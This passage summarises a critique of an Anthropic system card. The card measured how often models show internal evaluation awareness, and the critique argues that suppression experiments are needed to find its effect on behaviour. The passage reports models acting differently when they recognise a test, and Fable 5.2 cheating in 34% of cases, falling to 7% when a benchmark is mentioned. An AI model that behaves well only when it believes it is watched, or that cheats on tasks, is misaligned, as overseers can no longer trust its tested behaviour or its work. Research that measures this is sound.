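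*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the November 2026 card for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for internal evaluation awareness, where 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The main difficulty with these figures, as cheema objects, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

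The judge's verdict that awareness shaped a choice is an interpretation of readouts, and it can't replace an experiment that suppresses the awareness and counts the misaligned actions. In June 2026 Anthropic reported only modest behavioural effects in Claude Sonnet 5, although the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. If Fable 5.2's cheating really falls from 34% to 7% when a prompt mentions a benchmark, the effect may no longer be modest, and suppression experiments with better controls would be more useful than more counts of how often awareness appears.
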